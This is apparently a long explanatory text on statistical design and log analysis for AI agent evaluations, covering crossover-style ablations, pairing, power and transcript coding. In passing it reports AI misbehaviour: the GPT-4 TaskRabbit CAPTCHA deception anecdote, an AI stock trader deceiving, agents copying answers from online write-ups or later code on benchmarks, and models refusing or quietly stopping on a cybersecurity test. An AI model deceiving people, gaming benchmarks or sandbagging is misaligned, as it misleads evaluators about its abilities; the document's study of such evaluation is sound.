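In *Responder despondency* (2014), Senn argues that only a repeated crossover can reliably separate a patient's individual response from other variation. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) reprints an example of Senn's in which 71 patients took a drug at two doses. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower one. A drug that works at a low dose should also work at a higher one, so Senn attributes those 8 to variation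 in response from occasion to occasion. Some patients were probably more responsive than others in a lasting way, since chance alone would have produced about 13 responders to both doses instead of 20. But with only one occasion per dose, no one could tell which ones. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, a trial of four blood-pressure drugs, repeats two of the drugs in every patient for this reason.

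The same mistake is easy to make with a benchmark. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, with or without the planning tool. If a developer runs each task once with the tool and once without it, the tool will, on average, seem to help on ten tasks and hurt on another ten. The developer could easily invent an explanation for why the first ten needed planning.

Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, give a model that separates the sources of variation. For patient i, the difference between the two treatments in pair r is

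d = T + δᵢ + ξᵢᵣ.

T is the average effect over all patients. The term δᵢ is the difference between this patient's effect and that average, and its variance is ψ². The term ξᵢᵣ is noise that changes from pair to pair, and its variance is 2σ² because each difference combines two noisy measurements, each with variance σ². Differences between healthier and sicker patients don't appear because subtraction removes them.

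With one pair per patient, the observed differences have a total variance of ψ² + 2σ², and nothing in the data shows how much belongs to each part. With several pairs, the spread among one patient's own differences estimates 2σ², and whatever extra spread remains between patients estimates ψ². If n patients complete k pairs each, the estimate of the average effect has variance

ψ²/n + 2σ²/(nk).

More pairs per patient reduce only the noise term. Araujo and colleagues warn that treating all nk pairs as independent gives confidence intervals that are too narrow for patients in general whenever the effect varies between them. For the same reason, six pairs on each of five tasks are not thirty independent tests of whether the planning tool helps on tasks in general. Pooling all thirty is still a fair way to test whether the tool has any effect on any of the five tasks, because if it has none,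 its effect doesn't vary between them.

Mirza and colleagues credit Deborah Zucker's group with showing how Bayesian methods can combine N-of-1 trials into an estimate for a whole population. To estimate the effect for a single patient, Araujo and colleagues use partial pooling, as HiBayES does for benchmark tasks. They weight the patient's own result by kψ²/(kψ² + 2σ²) and give the remaining weight to the overall mean.

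A simulated asthma trial in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (Senn, 2024) shows how strong the adjustment can be. Twelve patients took two treatments in up to three pairs each, and one treatment raised the volume of air they could breathe out in a second by an average of 195 ml more than the other. The patients' own averages ranged from 50 to 348 ml, but most of that range was noise. Senn estimates the variance of the true effect between patients (ψ²) at 1,376 and the variance of a single pair's difference around a patient's true effect (2σ²) at 24,893. A patient with three pairs therefore gets a weight of only 14% on their own result, which moves the lowest and highest estimates to about 174 and 216 ml. The patients probably responded much alike, even though their raw averages differed sevenfold.

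### From patients to tasks

| N-of-1 trial | Agent experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | Task |
| Treatment | Configuration of the agent |
| Treatment period | Run |
| Washout | Fresh container and empty context |
| Period effect | Change in a hosted model or an outside service |
| Carryover | Notes, files or memories left by an earlier run |
| Placebo | Sham tool |

A container is an isolated copy of the software environment. Deleting it after a run and starting another from the same image removes every change the agent made. In a trial on a patient, a washout, the break between treatments, cannot guarantee that all effects of the earlier treatment are gone.

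Switching the tool on and off during a single run would be a more literal crossover, but it usually spoils the comparison because a plan the agent writes while it has the tool stays in its context and files after the tool is removed. The exception is a long job that divides into separate parts. If an agent has to convert twelve independent modules of a program, the developer can match them into six pairs of similar size, flip a coin to decide which module in each pair gets the tool, and start every module with an empty context. This gives six comparisons for roughly the work of one run. They show whether planning helps the agent convert a module, but leave out any benefit from planning across the whole program.

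### Six pairs, worked through

Suppose the developer instead does twelve complete runs in six pairs and flips a coin before each pair to decide which arm goes first. The first four pairs in the table are the original eight runs with their checkpoint scores, and the last two pairs are new. Only a score of ten out of ten counts as a success.

| Pair | First to run | Score with tool | Score without tool | Difference |
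|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with tool | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 2 | without tool | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | without tool | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | with tool | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| 5 | without tool | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| 6 | with tool | 10 | 8 | +2 |

The sign test uses only which run in each pair did better and treats every untied pair as a toss of a fair coin. Six wins in six have a probability of 1/64, and so do six losses, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. Five wins in five give 0.063, so the test needs at least six untied pairs to reach 0.05, and with exactly six, the same side must win every pair. Allowing for one loss requires at least nine untied pairs.

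The table contains five wins and a tie, so its p-value is 0.063. Counting only success or failure leaves four untied pairs and a p-value of 0.125. The original eight runs, paired the same way, have two wins and two ties, for a p-value of 0.5.

A randomisation test also uses the size of each difference. It works like the permutation test on checkpoint scores, except that scores can be swapped only within a pair, so the six coin flips allow 64 ways of labelling the runs. The observed differences add up to 19. Four of the 64 labellings give a total at least that far from zero, because the tie in pair 2 makes each of the extreme totals, 19 and −19, occur twice. The p-value is 4/64, again 0.063.

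The two tests give different p-values when the tool narrowly loses a pair. If the scores in pair 3 had been swapped, the sign test would give 0.38 because it counts that one-checkpoint loss the same as any other loss. The randomisation test would give 0.125 because the loss is small compared with the gains.

A paired t-test on the table's data, which assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.039 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.1 checkpoints. Senn warns that a t-test on so few pairs can reach levels of significance that a randomisation test could not, though he accepts that assuming a bell curve is sometimes the lesser evil when data are scarce. If a claim depends on whether p is 0.039 or 0.063, the randomisation test is the better guide, because the coin flips justify it without that assumption.

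Three pairs give such a poor estimate of the noise that a t-based interval must extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Senn suggests also using an estimate of the noise from earlier patients with the same disease, but giving it limited weight. A developer could similarly estimate the noise from earlier paired runs on similar tasks. The estimated effect would still come entirely from the new runs.

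### What pairing costs

A drawback of pairing is that it reduces the number of possible random arrangements of the runs. Senn points out that the 70 possible arrangements in Fisher's tea test would fall to 16 if the cups came in four pairs, with one cup of each kind in each pair.

If the developer had shuffled all twelve runs freely, with six per arm, there would have been 924 possible arrangements. The same scores would then give a two-sided p-value of 38/924, or 0.041, instead of 0.063. The developer can't switch to this figure afterwards, because a test has to match the randomisation actually used.

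Pairing helps when the two runs in a pair share conditions that differ from one pair to the next, because subtracting one result from the other removes the variation those conditions cause. But pairing also makes the noise estimate less certain. With six runs per arm, by the t-distribution, the shared conditions need to account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation before paired intervals become narrower. A developer with a fixed model and identical containers probably has much less shared variation than that and does better to randomize the run order without pairing. Pairing is worthwhile if the runs stretch over weeks on a hosted model that may change.

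Pass/fail results make pairing even less attractive, because so many pairs end in ties. If the tool raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, the run with the tool will beat the run without it in all six pairs only 3% of the time. Fisher's test with six unpaired runs per arm detects the same improvement 16% of the time. With ten runs per arm, the figures are 36% for pairing and 42% for Fisher's test. Graded scores help a lot. If they never tie and the run with the tool scores higher in 90% of pairs, all six pairs will favour the tool 53% of the time.

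### Drift between runs

Shamseer and colleagues point out that random order alone can fail when the patient is steadily improving or getting worse, because one treatment may happen to come later more often. Suppose improvements to an outside service that the agent uses add 0.2 checkpoints to each successive run. Six runs with the tool followed by six without would make the arm without the tool look 1.2 checkpoints better on average. Alternating the arms, always starting with the tool, would still make the arm without it look 0.2 better. Flipping a coin to decide which arm goes first in each pair raises the measured difference by 0.2 in some pairs and lowers it by 0.2 in others, so the errors tend to cancel.

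Alternating the order of the pairs, so that tool-then-none follows none-then-tool, removes a steady drift completely. Shamseer and colleagues describe this as counterbalancing. But it leaves the order almost fixed, and a randomisation test needs the order to be random. A compromise is to choose at random among the 20 sequences in which each arm goes first three times. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/20, or 0.10, so six pairs that all favour the same arm would no longer be significant by a randomisation test. For six pairs, independent coin flips seem better unless the developer expects a large drift.

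A developer can start both runs of a pair at the same moment from identical containers, so any update to the model reaches both arms at about the same time. N-of-1 trials don't have this option, because a patient can't take the drug and the placebo in the same month. The two agent runs should have separate hardware and request limits, or they may slow each other down.

The ability to restart also weakens the main argument for a crossover. Doctors use each patient as their own control because patients differ so much from one another. In an agent experiment, both arms can attempt identical copies of the task without taking turns, so any comparison on a shared task gives the developer the same benefit. The N-of-1 trial adds the discipline of a random schedule, a clean restart, repeated comparisons and a placebo.

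### What one run leaves for the next

A fresh container doesn't remove everything that earlier runs leave behind. An agent with long-term memory may store notes outside the container, and a run may leave files on a shared disk, changes in a database or branches in a code repository. A provider's prompt cache, which keeps text the model has already processed, should change the speed and price of a run but not its answers, so it can matter if the developer is measuring time or cost, or if runs have a time limit.

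Carryover usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool adds 40 points to the success rate, but when the run with the tool goes first in a pair, it leaves a plan in memory that gives the run without the tool half that benefit. If the developer wipes the memory between pairs, the tool appears to add 20 points in the half of the pairs where it goes first and 40 in the rest, for an average of 30. Randomizing the order doesn't correct this error, because the leftover plan helps only the runs without the tool.

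Araujo and colleagues advise against estimating carryover and subtracting it, because the usual model assumes that a drug carries over into a placebo period exactly as it does into another period on the same drug. They prefer to observe patients long enough for the earlier treatment to wear off. Herrett and colleagues did this in StatinWISE by analysing muscle symptoms only from the last week of each two-month period, though they accept that two months may have been too short for some patients. The equivalent for an agent is to delete its memory and restore every outside service before each run, then check that nothing from earlier runs remains.

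Crossover is the wrong design for testing the memory itself. The memory's benefit is supposed to build up from run to run, so wiping it would remove the effect the developer wants to measure. Each arm instead needs its own uninterrupted series of runs, and a series of ten runs counts as one observation of the memory's effect.

### Shared random numbers and saved states

Two runs that start from the same state can also share some of their randomness. A model uses random numbers to pick each token, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a method that lets different models use the same numbers. On several benchmark datasets, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same conclusions.

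One standard way to sample a token is to add a random bonus to each candidate's score and choose the highest total. Two models that receive the same bonuses will often choose the same token. Suppose the only options are yes and no, and one model outputs yes 60% of the time and the other 55%. They agree in 51% of cases if their bonuses are drawn separately and in 95% if the bonuses are shared. The remaining 5% equals the difference between their rates of outputting yes.

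Sharing random numbers within a pair could greatly reduce the number of pairs needed if the shared luck lasted through a whole run. If two arms have success rates of 55% and 45%, the difference within a pair has a variance of 0.495 when the runs are independent. If a single shared random number decided both outcomes, the variance would be 0.09, and less than a fifth as many pairs would give the same precision. An agent experiment will probably gain much less. Adding a planning tool changes the text the model sees from the first step, so the two runs soon diverge, and the same random numbers then apply to different choices. The developer also needs control of the sampling, which is easier with an open-weight model on the developer's own hardware than with a hosted one.

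*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* also shows that when more than two models are ranked by comparing their answers in pairs, coupled and ordinary sampling can produce different rankings, even with unlimited samples. The share of comparisons a model wins depends on which of its answers are paired with which of its rivals' answers, and coupling changes that pairing. An average success rate depends only on an arm's own results, so sharing random numbers doesn't change what it estimates. For an ablation, the average difference in scores is therefore safer to report than the share of pairs won.

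Branching from a saved state is another way to expose both conditions to the same early luck. The developer stops a run halfway, saves the container and the context, and continues from there several times with the tool and several times without it. Suppose half of all runs reach the midpoint in good shape and go on to succeed 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The difference in success between two complete, independent runs has a variance of 0.5. For two branches from the same midpoint, the variance is 0.18, and each branch requires running only the second half of the task.

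Branching from a saved midpoint measures only what the tool adds from that point onward, and a planning tool may help most at the start. The results also depend on which midpoint the developer saved. Twenty branches from one hopeless state will show almost no successes in either arm, even if the tool is useful elsewhere. The developer should therefore save states from several separate runs and treat each state as a single patient. Branches from the same state are like repeated observations of one patient, and Shamseer and colleagues call it a serious problem when researchers count those as independent.

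## Reading each run as a case

Every test so far has reduced a run to a score, so the developer's eight runs became eight pass-or-fail results or eight checkpoint counts. But each run also left a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and executed, often over hundreds of steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that pass rates leave out the information needed to interpret them. They use "log analysis" to mean systematically examining what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged the result. They also argue that reading a small set of logs closely is worth more than paying for additional runs, which is true for only some claims.

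### What one success proves

One valid success shows that an agent can do a task. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, since even ten in a row are compatible with a success rate of 26%. In the recurring example, the agent succeeded once without the planning tool, so the developer can't call the tool necessary.

The transcript has to show that the agent did the work itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a famous anecdote that fails this test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and deceive them into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and the prompts are not public. The story is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and carried out the scheme alone.

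A valid success is also weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of deception by an AI stock trader in which the researchers treated their one example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was.

### When the score mismeasures the agent

A failure caused by a broken tool is weak evidence about the agent's ability. A failure caused by an exhausted budget is harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues point out that running out of budget distorts a measurement of what the agent can do in general, but not of what it can do with that harness and budget. They also collect cases in which reading the logs changed a score or its meaning.

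| Evaluation | What the logs revealed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Agents found the answers in online write-ups | Some passes were not evidence of hacking skill |
| SWE-bench | Agents found later versions of the code in the repository's history | Some passes were not evidence of debugging skill |
| A cybersecurity test examined by the research group Transluce | Python packages were missing | Installing them raised performance by 10% |
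| A cybersecurity test at AISI | Models refused tasks or quietly stopped working | The scores understated what the models could do |
| HCAST (software tasks) | The scoring code had a bug | The test had underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers | The test had underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% |

Their own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Two language models then judged whether the failed runs should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight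 had database or grading errors. The main measure was the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts. Its average over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the flawed tasks.

Those averages imply that the agents scored below 2% on the excluded tasks, so removing half the benchmark was bound to nearly double the result. The search also covered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that agents passed but should have failed. The flaws are good reason to distrust the 20.8%, but the agents might not have scored 40% if the tasks had been repaired instead of removed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 runs that graders had scored as failures, has the same limitation and acknowledges it. A developer looking for grading errors should read the successful runs too.

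In a second case, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) overturned a comparison between two harnesses on the same airline benchmark, using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Across nine models, a general-purpose harness scored 13 percentage points lower than one built for the benchmark on the 41 tasks that involve the database. The benchmark grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose harness often stopped without triggering that ending. As a result, only 51% of its runs had been graded, compared with 98% for the other harness, and the leaderboard had stored the ungraded runs as failures.

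Liu graded the missing runs from the saved records, without running any agent. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, and passing those is weak evidence of skill. But in 23 of these runs the agent had made the database change that the task required, so solved tasks had been recorded as failures. Kirgis and colleagues are right about the value of reading runs here, because more runs would have repeated the error and made the false gap look more certain.

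The records can be wrong as well. Liu found the grader's actions mixed in with the agent's in 68% of the leaderboard's 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had never called a tool, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. The developer should check which program wrote each line before looking for evidence of skill in a record.

### Crediting a component

A transcript can show that an agent used a component and then succeeded, but not what would have happened without it. Finding that out takes a comparison, and a plain ablation, which just removes the component, may not be the right one. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions from databases. One of its tools translated structured requests into SQL, the standard database language. The translations were also the only place the agent could see the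 real table and column names.

In one setting, removing the translator lowered the success rate by 6.6 points, which was not significant. Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced it with a lookup that supplied the names but did not translate. The agent scored 24.9 points higher with the lookup than with neither tool, and 18.3 points higher than with the translator. Someone reading the successful transcripts would have seen the agent call the translator, use its output and pass, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that translation helped.

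Reading the runs can help explain a difference between two arms. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness for operating desktop software, then removed its parts one at a time and ran each version through the tasks once. Without a set of checks that included a fresh screenshot after each action, the agent failed 2 more of the 49 tasks. Neither failure came from the missing checks. In one, the agent misunderstood which capital letters to convert to lower case. In the other, it edited and saved the image, but the grader's own export then produced no file.

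Removing a different part, which inspects the computer before the agent starts, led to 3 losses in 50 tasks. The removal plausibly explains two of these losses, because the agent broke conventions that the inspection stage would have passed on and that the full agent had followed. However, this explanation rests on one run per task in each arm. Repeating those two tasks several times in both arms would test it with few extra runs.

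### Making the reading disciplined

Before the runs, the developer should write down what the transcripts ought to contain if the tool helps, and what would be evidence that it doesn't. For a monthly data migration in which some tables depend on others, the developer might predict that without the tool, the agent will start converting tables before listing their dependencies.

The reader then needs a coding scheme, a set of written definitions for sorting runs or steps into categories. *AgentRx* (2026) first marked every failure and drew categories from the notes, then froze the definitions and recoded the earlier transcripts. In each failed run, it also marked the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered, which separates the decisive mistake from the harmless ones in a long run. The developer can build such a scheme on old transcripts and leave the eight new ones untouched.

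*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing readers the transcripts in random order and not telling them what result the researcher expects. Hiding the arm is harder, because calls to the planning tool reveal it. A colleague can remove those calls and the final score before the reader codes the remaining actions. Afterwards, the reader can try to sort the transcripts into the two arms, four in each. As with Fisher's teacups, guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all eight right, so a perfect sort suggests that the blinding failed.

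At least two people should label each run independently. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis. They marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

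The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected if the readers assigned their labels independently. Kirgis and colleagues agreed with a separate team at Amazon on 41 of the 50 airline tasks, or 82%. One team flagged 25 tasks and the other 24, so e is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

Kappa can be low for rare categories even when two readers agree on most steps. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people coded a conversational agent's transcripts and reached a kappa of at least 0.65 on all but the two rarest of twelve categories. If two readers each flag three steps in a hundred and have only one in common, they agree on 96% of steps but have a kappa of 0.31. Eight runs give only a rough measure of agreement, so it is better to test the coding scheme on a larger set of old transcripts.

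Where possible, the questions should be about the agent's visible actions. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 transcripts and agreed more easily on failures such as code that contradicts the report than on failures in the agent's thinking. The agent's own explanations are also unreliable. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning often omitted the hint.

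### The planning tool's eight transcripts

Suppose the developer's readers agree on the following invented results.

| Arm | Checkpoints passed | Listed dependencies first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tool | 10 | Yes, in its plan | Success |
| With tool | 10 | Yes, in its plan | Success |
| With tool | 10 | No, never used the tool | Success |
| With tool | 6 | Yes, in its plan | Ran out of tokens |
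| Without tool | 10 | Yes, in a notes file | Success |
| Without tool | 5 | No | Converted a table too early |
| Without tool | 4 | No | Converted a table too early |
| Without tool | 3 | No | Lost its database connection |

The agent used the planning tool in only two of the three successes credited to it. In the success without the tool, the agent followed the same route by writing its own list. This suggests that the list matters more than the tool, which a third arm could test by telling the agent to list the dependencies first. The evidence for the list is still thin, because it appears in three of the four successes and one of the four failures, the same 3 against 1 split as before, with a p-value of 0.49.

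The run in which the agent ignored the tool still belongs in the tool arm. Moving it would undo the random assignment and could bias the comparison, since the agent may skip planning when a run is already going well. The lost connection justifies a replacement run only if the developer had a rule for such faults and applies it to both arms. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to excuse failures in the favoured arm and count them in the other.

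### Stories in noise

Critics object, with reason, that a long transcript gives a reader enough material to explain any result. Suppose a feature, such as running a test early, appears in half of all runs by chance. With four successes and four failures, the probability that it appears in every run of one group and none of the other is 1 in 128. A reader who considers a hundred independent features like this has a 54% chance of finding at least one that perfectly separates the successes from the failures.

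Summerfield and colleagues illustrate this risk with the ape-language research of the 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took it as a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found in the recordings that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

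Terrace's work is also the best reply to the critics, because it tested the story with the same kind of record. Events in agent transcripts are easier to count. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks from their harness, the agent's requests to see the screen rose from 61 to 195 across 26 image-editing tasks. Nine of those tasks ended before the main agent started in both arms. On all 17 others, the agent made more requests without the checks (two-sided sign test, p of about 1 in 65,000). The estimated cost rose by 57%. One sweep per arm was too little to show whether the checks improve the score, but it was enough to show that they reduce requests to see the screen. This is unsurprising, because without the checks the agent had to ask for screenshots it used to receive automatically.

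The 17 tasks count as 17 comparisons, however many looks each one contains. The developer has only one task, so each run contributes one number, such as how many tables the agent had to convert again. If every run with the planning tool had fewer repeats than every run without it, the permutation test would give a p-value of 0.029. If the developer had predicted this result before the runs, it would be reasonable evidence that the tool reduces rework. The developer would need more runs to show that less rework leads to more completed migrations.

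## The view that a few runs cannot rank agents

The number of extra runs the developer needs depends on how much the planning tool helps, and detecting a modest improvement would take hundreds. Sceptics conclude that when an experiment is too small to detect an effect, exact tests, priors, stopping rules and pairing all fail because the runs contain too little information.

Suppose the developer already knows that the agent succeeds half the time without the tool, and that the tool either does nothing or raises the rate to 60%. Each success with the tool is then 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, times as probable if the tool works, and each failure is 0.8 times as probable. Three successes and one failure multiply the odds that it works by 1.2³ × 0.8, or about 1.4. Even four successes in four runs would multiply them by only 2.1, and multiplying them by 20 would take 17 straight successes. A reader who initially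 gave the tool a 20% chance of working would raise that to 26% after three successes and one failure, or to 34% after four successes. No other analysis can get more from the same runs, because this ratio contains all their evidence about the two hypotheses.

### How many runs a difference needs

A power calculation gives the number of runs an experiment needs from the noise, the size of the effect, the false-alarm rate and the power. Let the two arms have true success rates p and q, with n runs each, and let Δ be the difference between p and q. The observed difference varies around Δ with a standard error of √(V/n), where

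V = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall short. To reach 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So Δ must equal 2.8 × √(V/n), which gives

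n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ², or about 7.85 × V/Δ².

For success rates of 50% and 60%, V is 0.49 and Δ² is 0.01, so the experiment needs 385 runs per arm. At $90 a run, those 770 runs would cost about $69,000.

For success rates of 20% and 90%, V is 0.25 and Δ² is 0.49, so the formula gives four runs per arm. The formula underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. With four runs per arm, Fisher's test would detect this difference only 27% of the time. The detection rate rises to 79% with eight runs per arm and 83% with nine. A small experiment can therefore usually detect a difference this large, and the sceptics' case applies to modest effects.

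The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore need about 9 full runs of SWE-bench Verified to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Ranking many agents takes even more data, because each comparison has to meet a stricter threshold. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark, makes 78 pairwise comparisons and applies the Holm correction, which sets the strictest threshold at 0.05/78. That raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.41 and more than doubles the data required. The benchmark reports that, with one run per task, the smallest score difference it could reliably detect ranged from 0.115 to 0.266, and it found no differences within two groups of configurations whose scores were closer than that. Few leaderboards publish their smallest detectable difference.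 *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public releases of agent results and concluded that they often do not support naming a winner between two closely ranked neighbours.

The formula also requires choosing Δ before the experiment. Jarmak advises using the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that an effect large enough to matter may be larger than any effect likely to exist. Both are right, for different purposes. A developer who would ship the tool only for a 20-point gain can plan for that size and accept missing smaller gains. But someone judging a surprising result after the experiment should ask what size of effect was plausible, not what size they hoped for.

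For graded scores, the noise has to be estimated from earlier runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate. After a pilot of five runs with normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true variance extends from about a third to eight times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to the variance, so it is just as uncertain. Jarmak repeats advice from reinforcement learning to use at least 20 pilot runs.

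### Errors of sign and of magnitude

Most experiments that are too small for their effect end without a significant result. The ones that reach significance exaggerate the effect, because only extreme estimates can pass the threshold. Reaching significance in so few runs can seem to show that the effect is strong, but Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, calls this apparent strength a statistical artefact.

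Gelman and Carlin measure the problem with two quantities. The type S error rate is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign, so that the worse arm appears better. The exaggeration ratio, or type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. If the true effect is D, the standard error is s, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the power is

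Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96).

The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and dividing it by the total gives the type S error rate. Gelman and Carlin estimate the exaggeration ratio by simulating many experiments and averaging the significant results.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a published finding that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Voters rarely change their minds during a campaign, so they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study of that size would have 6% power. A statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time, and would average 9.7 times the true difference in size.

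The table gives the same quantities for a planning tool that raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The first two rows use Fisher's test and exact probabilities, and the rest use the bell-curve approximation.

| Runs per arm | Chance of a significant result | Average gap when significant | Significant results that favour the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 100 points | 16% |
| 10 | 2% | 62 points | 8% |
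| 100 | 30% | 18 points | 0.1% |
| 385 | 80% | 11 points | almost none |

If the true gap between two arms is 10 points, an experiment with only a few runs can reach significance only by greatly overstating it. With four runs per arm, a result is significant only when one arm succeeds every time and the other never does, which is ten times the true gap. With ten runs per arm, the smallest significant gap is 50 points, such as 10 successes against 5.

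A significant result is also weak evidence that the tool helps at all. With ten runs per arm, a significant result in the tool's favour occurs in 2.0% of experiments if the tool adds 10 points, and in 0.6% if it does nothing and both arms succeed half the time. Such a result is about three times as likely if the tool helps, so it would raise a developer's belief that the tool helps from 20% to 44%.

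Some statisticians think these calculations are overused. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that it is better to test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum while controlling false alarms. The calculations also depend on a guess about the true effect, so a sceptic can discredit almost any significant result by assuming a small enough effect. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025) reports that Gelman has said he would not use the method in practice and that its value is mainly "rhetorical".

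The objection has force when someone uses the calculation to dismiss a particular result, but less when someone uses it to warn about a design. The 50-point minimum for ten runs per arm follows from Fisher's test alone, without any guess about the tool, and a developer can look it up before paying for the first run.

### An earlier case in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error, met this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. They averaged the results in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value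 of 0.0016. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Most published scores on that benchmark came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median score required 50 to 100 runs, and that one algorithm might be better than another with a higher published score.

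Few researchers could afford 100 training runs, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" did not tell them to stop publishing small experiments. It recommended reporting intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less from one set of training runs to the next. This recovered some information that the median had discarded, because each algorithm had scores from 26 games to summarise. Better analysis can recover almost no extra information from four pass-or-fail results on one task.

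### The Resolution Hypothesis

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the sceptics' view using language-model agents. It studies agent evolution, a family of methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. A language model called the proposer writes an artifact, which may be a prompt, a written skill, a set of memories or new harness code. The agent attempts some tasks with the artifact, a selector keeps the artifacts that score well, and the loop repeats. Papers in this field disagree about which methods work, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that noisy scores were the reason. They hypothesized that proposers do write improvements but the scores are too noisy for the selector to identify them.

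They carried out 1,030 evolution runs with seven methods and six models. An evolution run is the whole loop from the starting artifact to the final one, so it contains many ordinary runs. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins) and Terminal-Bench. For each combination of method, model and benchmark they tested, they usually completed 8 evolution runs, then ran each final artifact on all the test tasks 8 or 16 times. This came to more than 2.1 million test runs.

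Repeating both the evolution run and the test sweep separates two kinds of noise. Scores vary between sweeps of the test tasks with the same artifact, with variance σ², and artifact quality varies between evolution runs of the same method, with variance τ². A score from one evolution run and one sweep therefore has variance σ² + τ². The standard deviation σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and τ from 0 to 12.3. A single reported score typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

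Zeng and colleagues then examined 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method's median reported lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one evolution run.

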